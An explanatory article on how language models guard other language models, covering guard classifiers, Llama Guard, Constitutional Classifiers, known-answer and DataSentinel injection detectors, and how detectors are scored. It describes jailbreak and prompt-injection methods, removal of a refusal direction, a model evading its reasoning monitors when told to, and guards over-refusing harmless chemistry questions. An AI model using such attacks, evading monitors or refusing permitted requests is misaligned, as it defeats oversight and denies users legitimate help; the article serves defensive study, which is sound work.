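# Language models as targets and as components of their own safety defences

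## What does it mean for a language model to guard a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each possible next token, adds one to the sequence and repeats. Developers train such models to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks with tools such as email. They also train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with malware or biological weapons. But this training is not fully reliable. Users find wordings that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, and outsiders plant instructions in web pages and documents that a model will later process. Developers therefore add checks around the model, and most of these checks are, or depend on, language models.

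The guarded model is the model that users or programs talk to and that the defence protects. A detector is any component that scores an input, an answer or an internal state for being an attack or being harmful. A guard model is a detector that is a separate language model and classifies text as safe or unsafe.

### One request on its way through

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The question is harmless, even sensible, but it shares most of its words with harmful questions.

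In the prompt check, a detector scores the question. If the score is high, the system sends the user a stock refusal without passing the question to the guarded model. *NeuroFilter* (2026) proposes an early filter like this for AI agents, on the grounds that it avoids spending computing power on an answer the system would throw away. If the question passes, the guarded model generates an answer or refuses on its own account. A second check then covers the answer. A detector that sees only the answer, in this case a list of chemicals and the gases they give off, has a harder job than an exchange classifier, a guard model that reads the answer together with the prompt. Finally, the system delivers the answer, withholds it or sends the request elsewhere.

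Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) survey such guardrails in *SoK*. They sort them along the same timeline (before, during and after generation) and reduce each guardrail's decision to allow or block. In their definition, an attack succeeds only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the guarded model produces harmful text in the same attempt. How much protection the guardrail adds depends on whether it and the model tend to fail on the same prompts.

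Counts from a real pipeline make the path more concrete. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports on a filter with two cut-offs. Prompts that score above the upper one go no further, while for prompts in a middle band the filter also reviews the answer. In one configuration it blocked 517 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 181 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that resemble them. It also blocked 24 of the safe ones. The guarded model itself refused only three more, so most of the needless refusals came from the guard. The middle band is a simple relative of the cascade, in which a cheap detector sees everything and passes suspicious items to a costlier one. (In an ensemble, several detectors score the same item and the system combines their scores into one decision.)

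Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a path like this in public. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request to its Fable 5 and 5.1 models and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. They can block a request before the answer starts or partway through it. By default, Anthropic's own apps then send many of the blocked requests to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes these classifier blocks from refusals by the model itself, although software that calls the model receives the same "refusal" signal for both. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the checks were broad enough in June 2026 for the question "What is protein?" to trigger the switch.

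### Why text can steer a model

A programmer can mark part of a database query as data, and the database will then never execute that part, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted material as one text, and only ever predicts the next token. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares this with the old telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands into it. Moving the commands to a separate channel fixed the problem in the telephone network.

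Developers mark who is speaking by putting tags around the system's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering that falls short of a hard security boundary. An experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) shows why. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, often linear, on a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes text. The probes learned to tell apart the tags around identical passages, so they could learn nothing from the wording. The researchers then put a whole conversation about gardening inside user tags and found that style overrode the label. The probes still gave passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning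 an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked in 2% of the cases where the probes measured the least confusion of this kind and in 70% of those where they measured the most.

Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one internal vector and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The observer's smallest possible error is

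error = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap. With TV at 0.9 the observer is wrong 5% of the time, and only complete separation brings the error to zero. For the vectors at the model's entrance some overlap is certain, because the word "the" has the same vector whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where the model has already mixed in context, the overlap is an assumption of the proof. It is a plausible assumption, but the theorem then denies only a guarantee. An error of one in a million would satisfy it as well as an error of one in three.

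The theorem also does not apply to designs that enforce the separation of instructions from data from outside the model or build it in. In 2024, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues defined a formal measure of this separation in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, and every model they tested scored poorly. In *ASIDE* (2025), Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues rotated the vectors of all data tokens so that they differ from those of instruction tokens from the start. This increased separation substantially but did not make it complete, and the models resisted injections better on benchmarks.

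Refusal has a different weakness because the model learns it from examples instead of following a rule in its code. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and it learns to refuse text that looks like those requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, find that the model also learns innocent cues that happened to occur in the requests, and then refuses harmless questions that contain the same cues. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks the probability of refusal during training and finds that it rises to about 10% for normal prompts partway through.

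A model's tendency to refuse can also fail under attack. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found a single direction in the activations of each of four models whose removal was enough to switch off refusal. All six attack methods they examined weakened that direction, by up to 83%. Safety engineers ordinarily try to design systems so that a partial failure blocks the action, but here a partial failure can lead the model to comply. Developers therefore report refusal as a rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

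### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two kinds of attack exploit these weaknesses, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer by trying to make the model give help it should refuse. For example, if a film studio tells its chatbot not to reveal how a new film ends, a fan might ask it for a bedtime story with the same characters and last scene. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user by hiding instructions in material that the model processes. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains an invisible line telling the model to approve the candidate.

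The difference matters when building a detector. The bedtime story requests forbidden content, so a detector can check whether the content is allowed. The line in the CV is an order to approve a candidate, which is normally allowed, and the only thing wrong with it is where it came from. Definitions of injection vary, though. Ye and colleagues also count a chat message as an injection if the user writes it to look as if it came from a more privileged speaker, such as the system.

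### The jobs a model can do in a defence

A language model most visibly guards another as a separate classifier, as in Anthropic's checks. A developer can also ask a model whether the request it received or the answer it wrote is harmful. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, put that question to the models they were testing. The models unanimously rated almost every chemical or explosives request in the set as harmful. Yet two of them, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, complied with many of these requests when the testers added jailbreaks. Correctly rating a plain request as harmful therefore doesn't show that a model will refuse the same request in a jailbreak.

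The guarded model can also supply internal signals without being prompted to make a judgement. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations to catch cyber abuse.

Language models do other safety jobs before or after deployment. They write training data. Coalson and Hong, for example, had each model produce its own refusals to 5,000 harmful prompts, because refusals borrowed from another model differ in tone and hamper training. Models also play the attacker in red-teaming, the organised attempt to defeat a defence to measure how well it works. In one of the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, a language model proposes wordings, receives a score for each, and is trained further on those scores to improve its next proposals.

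After an attack, a grader decides whether it worked. Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to score each answer from 0 to 1 on compliance with the harmful request, relevance to it, and the share of expected harmful content that the answer contained. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on harmful content. Researchers use such verdicts to calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, and to count universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most questions in a harmful domain (more than 75% for Timm and colleagues).

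The models used in all these roles have weaknesses like those of the guarded model. Guard models and graders both receive the attacker's text in the same stream of tokens as their own instructions. Timm and colleagues met a milder version of the problem while building their test. Commercial models kept refusing to rate the draft prompts, so they used openly downloadable ones instead. The drafts themselves came from a model that had to be jailbroken first. Their grader agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 answers but missed 23.6% of the successful attacks, an error that makes a defence look better than it is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, at least when testers instruct it to try.

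Developers use models anyway because fixed rules cannot recognise meaning. A rule can block a known phrase, but as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase it endlessly. Wang and colleagues describe early filters that measured how improbable a prompt's wording was. These caught attacks that end in gibberish but did little against attacks in readable prose. Rules also misfire on harmless text. In the Jev experiments, a keyword rule for spotting refusals misclassified a friendly answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

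Rules are most useful for limiting what an agent may do. David C recommends setting these limits outside the model, so that it has no access to sensitive tools while it reads a stranger's email. The limits reduce the damage an injection can do even if no detector notices it. They help much less with a chatbot, where the harmful result is the text itself and someone has to judge what it means.

No judge of meaning will be perfect, whether rule or model. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite text, a guard program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. For some policies, no such algorithm exists. The proof does not establish how often a given guard errs, which has to be measured.

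### Scoring a detector

A detector flags a prompt when the prompt's score is above a set threshold. Here are ten invented prompts, five of them attacks, with the scores an imaginary detector might give them.

| Prompt | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Open request for malware | attack | 0.97 |
| The same request as a film script | attack | 0.88 |
| How to "kill" a frozen computer process | harmless | 0.74 |
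| Web page with a hidden order to forward the user's mail | attack | 0.69 |
| Request for malware in a rare language | attack | 0.52 |
| School question about proteins | harmless | 0.45 |
| Request for malware posing as a repair job | attack | 0.31 |
| Plot summary of a crime novel | harmless | 0.22 |
| Train times for Sunday | harmless | 0.08 |
| Converting grams to cups | harmless | 0.03 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags four of the five attacks, a detection rate (or true-positive rate) of 80%. It also flags one of the five harmless prompts, the one about the frozen process, so its false-positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 40%. At 0.25, the detector catches every attack but flags two harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 40%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate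 at the same threshold. The grader of Timm and colleagues detected 76.4% of successful jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 2.3%.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The table has five of each, which makes 25 pairs. The two highest-scoring attacks each outscore all five harmless prompts, the next two outscore four each, and the last outscores three. The attack therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. A perfect ranking would give 1, and random scores would give about 0.5.

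All these figures also depend on which attacks the test included. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks collected before the defence existed. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original reports.

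## How does a language model judge text as safe or harmful?

The simplest way to judge a text is to ask a language model whether it is harmful. Researchers tried this early, with some success. Later detectors use a model trained for this job, give a model a written policy to apply, or score an answer while the guarded model is still writing it.

### Asking a model directly

In *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023), a model first answers the user. The system then copies the answer into a template with a fixed question about whether the text contains harmful content, and sends it to a second instance of a model, which has to reply yes or no. The second instance can be the same model that wrote the answer. It doesn't see the user's prompt, so a jailbreak can reach it only through the answer.

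The experiment tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, both long superseded, as judges of 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model. GPT-3.5 detected 98% of its own harmful answers and flagged none of its harmless ones. Llama 2 did worse, and its results depended on the order of the question and the text in the prompt. When the question came first, it flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including replies to requests such as how to open a spreadsheet. Putting the question after the text reduced that false-positive rate to 9%, and reduced the rate on GPT-3.5's harmless answers from 80% to 38%, which is still far too high for a real service. The detection rate stayed between 96% and 100% throughout.

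The test is too small to support Phute and colleagues' conclusion that the check reduces attack success to "virtually 0". A detection rate of 98% on 50 items means one miss, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 89% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). The researchers also picked out explicitly harmful answers by hand for Llama 2, and no attacker tried to write answers that would get past the check.

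Llama 2 also sometimes failed to answer "yes" or "no" as required, so the researchers had to sort its replies into the two categories themselves. They suggested forcing the model to choose between the two words, and guard models do something similar.

### Guard models and their scores

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that many later guard models follow. The team at Meta found existing moderation services unsuitable for chatbots because each enforced a fixed policy and none distinguished user requests from assistant replies. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) to classify both.

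Each prompt to Llama Guard has four parts: a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. In the team's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should rate the user's message safe and the assistant's reply unsafe, and give the code for the criminal planning category.

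The team took opening prompts from a public Anthropic collection and had a Llama model generate answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red-teamers then labelled 13,997 prompts and answers. The team used three quarters of them for training and kept the rest for testing. They also altered some training examples by deleting the violated category from the list and changing the label to "safe". This taught the model to apply the list it was given instead of a general notion of harm.

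The first word of Llama Guard's output is either "safe" or "unsafe", and each is a single token. Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token it could choose. To turn logits into probabilities, the system raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Suppose the logit is 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe", and the other tokens can be ignored:

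P(unsafe) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82.

The score of 0.82 depends only on the gap between the two logits, which is 1.5 here. The detector flags this text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9, which would require a gap of about 2.2. A developer can therefore make the detector stricter or more lenient by changing the threshold, without retraining it. The score is useful for ranking texts, but it doesn't guarantee that 82% of texts with this score are harmful, so the developer has to check that on labelled examples.

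Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with two moderation services on three test sets, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure averages precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, over all detection rates, so a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Llama Guard's own test set (prompts) | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
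| OpenAI moderation service | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard and OpenAI's service each came first on the set built around their own policy. Llama Guard had a further advantage at home, since its test items were a random quarter of the collection that supplied its training data. ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, is the fairest of the three, because according to the team none of the detectors had trained on it. Llama Guard still led there, by a much smaller margin. (Its drop from 0.945 to 0.626 is harder to interpret. Scores on this measure fall when harmful items are rarer, and almost half of the prompts in Llama Guard's own collection are unsafe.)

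Because the categories are part of the prompt, a developer can replace them. On OpenAI's dataset, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872. The small gain from switching categories suggests that the model relied mostly on the policy it had learned in training. Further training had a larger effect. After fine-tuning on 20% of ToxicChat's training data, Llama Guard did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of it.

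Later guard models kept the basic scheme but varied what the model reports or how much it reasons before giving a verdict. Of those that Wang and colleagues survey, WildGuard (2024) judges at once whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Meta's Prompt Guard (2024), a small classifier with 86 million parameters, looks for jailbreaks and injections. GuardReasoner (2025) writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The training data also changed for Llama Guard 3, a successor to Llama Guard. According to Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, its developers used language models to generate examples of misused search tools and code interpreters, and chose safe examples close to the boundary with harmful ones to reduce false alarms.

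### Guards that read a written policy

A conventional classifier learns a policy indirectly, from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to it. If the policy changes, the developer needs new labels and has to retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two openly downloadable models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that take the developer's written policy as input along with the text to be judged. The model reasons about how the policy applies to the text before giving a verdict. The policy doesn't have to concern safety in the usual sense. A gaming forum, for example, could write one to find posts about cheating.

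Llama Guard already had a list of categories in its prompt. The gpt-oss-safeguard models differ mainly in their reasoning step and training. They are based on OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI rewarded for matching the judgements of human experts, to teach it to reason from the policy to the verdict. Developers can read the reasoning and revise a policy that the model misapplies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) adds that the models handle only text and have three settings for how much reasoning they do.

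OpenAI's main internal test gave the models several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger safety model scored 46.3% and GPT-5, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%. Accuracy on each individual policy would be higher, because one wrong verdict makes the whole item count as wrong. For example, if there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. The safety model's three-point lead is modest, and the test is OpenAI's own.

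OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It also says that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to apply to everything on a large platform. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find the relevant content and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs alongside the service without delaying it, and the system intervenes if it finds something unsafe.

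### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, also start from a written policy but use it to generate training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks that would give non-experts detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used one classifier to read the guarded model's input and another to read its output.

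The policy, which the team calls a constitution, is a list of harmful topics and a list of harmless ones. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list includes household chemicals and school chemistry. It also includes plainly harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to make a fake ID, because the classifier should not flag them.

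A "helpful-only" model, one that Anthropic has not trained to refuse, then generates requests for every topic on the lists and writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. Next, programs and models augment the data by making altered copies of each example. They translate it, paraphrase it, change the surrounding instructions or wrap it in a known type of jailbreak, sometimes combining several of these changes. Each copy keeps the original's meaning and label, so the classifier learns to recognise a forbidden request in many forms. In the team's experiments, detection generally improved with more training data and with more kinds of alteration.

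Adding examples generated from the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, even though their training data already included a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. This is probably because a classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, and so misses more attacks.

The team fine-tuned language models on this data. The input classifier works much like Llama Guard. A template describes the task, includes the conversation and stops in the middle of a sentence, so that the model's next words are the verdict. The team also trained it to flag any attempt to agree on a secret code with the guarded model. The output classifier sees only the answer and could not understand one written in a code that the prompt had set up. (Anthropic's 2026 successor deals with this problem by using an exchange classifier.)

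The classifiers worked best when they were built from a model that had only learned to predict text. Those built from models already trained as assistants did worse, probably because these models already had a broader notion of harm that conflicted with the constitution.

### Scoring an answer while it is being written

Chatbots show their answers as they write them, so a check that waits for the end either delays the whole answer or comes too late. The output classifier therefore updates its score after every token. An extra layer, called a value head, converts the activations at that point into a probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the probability passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

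To train it, Sharma and colleagues minimise

loss = λ × L_text + Σ BCE(y, pₜ),

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, pₜ is the score after token t, and the sum runs over all tokens. BCE, binary cross-entropy, penalises a score for being far from the label. For a harmful answer it is −ln pₜ, so a score of 0.1 costs 2.30 and a score of 0.9 only 0.11. Every token of a harmful answer counts, including the innocent-looking opening, which pushes the classifier to raise its score as soon as there is any evidence. L_text is the usual penalty for mispredicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. It keeps the model from drifting too far from ordinary text prediction.

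The system can't take back a decision to stop. Suppose the scores after four tokens are 0.05, 0.10, 0.62 and 0.30, with a threshold of 0.50. The system ends the answer at the third token, so the lower fourth score can't change the outcome. The classifier should therefore train on the highest score so far (0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.62), which matches how the system will use it. But then the model learns only from the highest-scoring token, and training can become unstable. Over the first three quarters of training, the team gradually shifts from the plain scores to the running maximum. Halfway through that shift, the fourth token in the example would count as 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.46.

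To test whether the classifier stops harmful answers soon enough, the team cut off blocked answers where the classifier would have stopped them and had a model check the text before that point. In 1.17% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the user would already have seen harmful information.

The design gives up some accuracy for speed. Next-token prediction, which the input classifier uses, also did better on outputs, but the team chose the value head because it made scoring during generation simpler.

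### What the tests of the Constitutional Classifiers found

The two best-known results come from different systems. People attacked a strict prototype, while the low refusal rate and cost were measured on a later version that had been tested only with automated attacks.

The prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the same model. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. When the graders required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six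 across all their reports.

This is good evidence that classifiers can make universal jailbreaks hard to find. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for it to be deployed. The grading was also imperfect. The highest-scoring reports mostly relied on rewording the questions until they were nearly harmless, or on very long answers that scored points because of their length. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

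To see how much each part contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different configurations:

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low for a model that never refuses, probably because the participants had already toned down many of their questions to get past the classifiers. Even so, the classifiers added far more protection than refusal training did.

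For the later version, the team built smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the harmless list and restricted the policy to chemical weapons. A program combined known and new jailbreak techniques into attacks on ten questions. The team kept 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. No single technique worked on all ten questions. However, the team had chosen its thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its own jailbreak dataset, which may have inflated the result somewhat.

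In 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refusals. These extra refusals mainly affect people who ask about chemistry. In a sample of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, the guarded model refused 3.6% on its own and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally flagged harmless text less often.

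The team estimated the extra computing cost at 23.7% from the prices of the models involved, assuming an efficient implementation. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier without fine-tuning, prompting it directly, with written reasoning, or with 32 worked examples. All three stopped fewer attacks, refused more ordinary conversations and cost more than the trained classifier. A small trained classifier can therefore beat a larger model that is only prompted when the policy is narrow and stable.

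### Cost, delay, policy and context

| Approach | Computing cost | Delay | Changing the policy | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check by prompt | A second model call | Waits for the full answer | Reword the question | The answer |
| Llama Guard | A separate 7B model, one token per basic verdict | Small before the answer; otherwise waits for it | Edit the categories, or fine-tune for a larger change | The conversation |
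| gpt-oss-safeguard | A 20B or 120B model that also writes out its reasoning | Longest per verdict | Edit the written policy | The policy and a message, an answer or a whole chat |
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | About 23.7% on top of the guarded model | Scores during the answer | Revise the lists, generate new data and retrain | Input and output separately |

The policy-reading approach can add about as much computation as Anthropic's. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. If the rest ran the guarded models, safety reasoning added up to about 19% to their computation, though the figure covers several products and is not directly comparable. Hardware requirements also differ less than model sizes do. TechInformed reports that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, and *Harmfulness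 Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) puts a typical 7B guard at about 14 GB.

The delay a guard adds depends on its size and on whether it checks the prompt or the answer. Wang and colleagues found that most guards that check only the prompt added almost no waiting time, and some saved time by stopping requests early. The same guard took longer when it checked the answer. GuardReasoner was slow even on prompts because it writes out its reasoning first. Wang and colleagues also tested SelfDefend, a more developed form of the self-check. A second instance of the model examines the prompt while the first answers, which hides most of the delay. But the simpler of SelfDefend's two versions flagged 22.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, which only sound toxic.

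### How guard models compare on shared tests

Wang and colleagues ran nine types of jailbreak against Llama 3 8B behind a range of guards, the newest from January 2025. The prompts came from or built on four public collections: JailbreakHub, JailbreakBench, MultiJail (in Bengali) and SafeMTData. GPT-4o judged the answers. The results for guards that check the prompt were:

| Guard | Attacks that passed the guard | Attacks that succeeded |
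|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| SelfDefend (version that first summarises the user's intent) | 36.1% | 15.0% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% |

Llama Guard stopped about 30% of the attacks but lowered the success rate by only one percentage point, which means Llama 3 would have refused most of those prompts anyway. None of the guards in the table helped against X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation. It succeeded at least 91% of the time against each guard.

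Prompt Guard's results were the most uneven. It caught all 1,000 prompts from JailbreakHub but missed 94% of the prompts from two other attacks, one of which splits a request into harmless-looking pieces. JailbreakHub's prompts were public in 2023, a year before Prompt Guard's release, so they could have been in its training data. The classifier would also have produced much the same results if it had learned only the general style of well-known jailbreaks.

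A more recent comparison, by Mohammad and Bayazıt, covers eight test sets but identifies the guards only as A to D. It uses F1, which combines precision with the detection rate, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. A perfect detector scores 100.

| Test set | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C | Guard D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 70.2 | 75.8 | 86.2 | 88.4 |
| HarmBench | 97.6 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 98.1 |
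| OpenAI's moderation set | 77.4 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 81.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 98.3 | 89.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| ToxicChat | 52.9 | 66.4 | 71.8 | 78.9 |
| WildGuardMix | 74.8 | 57.1 | 82.9 | 86.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 66.1 | 58.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| XSTest | 86.9 | 80.6 | 84.1 | 93.9 |

The guards' ranking changes from one test set to another. Guard A is nearly perfect on HarmBench and comes last on ToxicChat. Some of this variation reflects policy, since each guard and each test set defines harm differently. Mohammad and Bayazıt also present their own detector, which reads activations, and report that its average of 89.3 beats Guard D's 87.8. But the eight scores they list for Guard D average 90.3, which would put Guard D ahead. Their detector also had an advantage on WildGuardMix, because they trained it on the training portion of that collection.

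Without the names of the four guards, we cannot check whether they were trained on any of these sets. All eight were public well before the comparison, and at least ToxicChat and WildGuardMix include portions intended for training.

The same doubt applies to the public results for gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI reports that the model scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and slightly lower on ToxicChat. The company does not say whether either set was in the training data.

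## Can an attack be detected by how the model reacts to it?

A guard model classifies text by its meaning, which helps little when an injected instruction looks as ordinary as the hidden line in the CV. The instruction's effect is easier to notice, because a model that was given one task starts doing another. Some detectors therefore run a model on the suspect text under controlled conditions and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Others alter the text, on the assumption that this will stop an attack from working or make it easier to recognise.

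### Repeating a secret

Known-answer detection goes back to a 2022 Twitter post by Yohei Nakajima. The system generates a random string, the secret key, and tells a model to repeat it once and ignore the text that follows. It then appends the suspect text. If the key is missing from the output, the model has probably followed an instruction in that text, and the system flags it. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a line from a film review. When the suspect text is only that line, the model repeats the key. When an attacker adds an instruction to classify the sentiment of a second review, the model answers "negative" without the key.

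With g for the model, s for the instruction containing the key k, and x for the suspect text, the rule is

flag x if k ∉ g(s ‖ x),

where ‖ joins two texts. The rule doesn't mention harm, so the detector needs no list of forbidden topics. It does need text that shouldn't contain instructions, such as a web page or a product review. A user's own message is nearly always an instruction, which makes the method a poor fit for jailbreaks.

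Liu and colleagues tried this indirect test with an ordinary Mistral 7B model. It flagged between 1% and 10% of clean texts, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of the injections from NeuralExec, an attack that optimises the wording around the injected instruction. When they asked the same model directly whether a text contained injected instructions, it flagged at least 89% of the clean texts. Prompt Guard caught every NeuralExec injection but flagged 60% to 100% of the clean texts. The indirect test worked far better than the direct question, but a false-positive rate of 10% is still high for a system that reads mostly harmless documents.

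### Making the detector easier to hijack

Some of these errors occur because nobody trained the model for the test. It may ignore an injected instruction and repeat the key, so the attack goes unnoticed. DataSentinel corrects this by fine-tuning the detector to be *more* vulnerable to injection, so that it readily follows the injected instructions that a guarded model should resist.

The training simulates a contest between the detector g and an attacker. The attacker wants to get past g and also make the guarded model f produce some output y. The objective is

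min over g of { mean [ max over x of ( −ℓ(k, g(s_d ‖ x)) − α·ℓ(y, f(s_t ‖ x)) ) ] + β·mean [ ℓ(k, g(s_d ‖ c)) ] }.

Here s_d is the instruction to repeat the key, s_t is the instruction for the real task, x is a text containing an injection, and c is a clean text. The loss ℓ is again a negative logarithm, here of the probability that a model gives to an output, so it is small when that output is likely. The three terms work as follows:

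- **−ℓ(k, g(s_d ‖ x))** is high when the detector repeats the key despite the injection. The attacker chooses x to raise it, and training changes g to lower it.
- **−α·ℓ(y, f(s_t ‖ x))** is high when the injection works on the guarded model. Without this term, the attacker could get past the detector by writing something harmless. The number α sets how much it counts.
- **β·mean [ ℓ(k, g(s_d ‖ c)) ]** penalises the detector for losing the key on clean texts. Without it, the detector could catch every attack by never repeating the key at all. The number β sets its weight.

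Solving this exactly would take far too long, so the researchers alternate between improving the attack and training the detector. A search program spends ten steps improving a string that goes between the clean text and the injected instruction. The detector then trains for 500 steps on the results, and the cycle runs three times. This takes about three hours on one graphics processor, or $0.90 of rented time.

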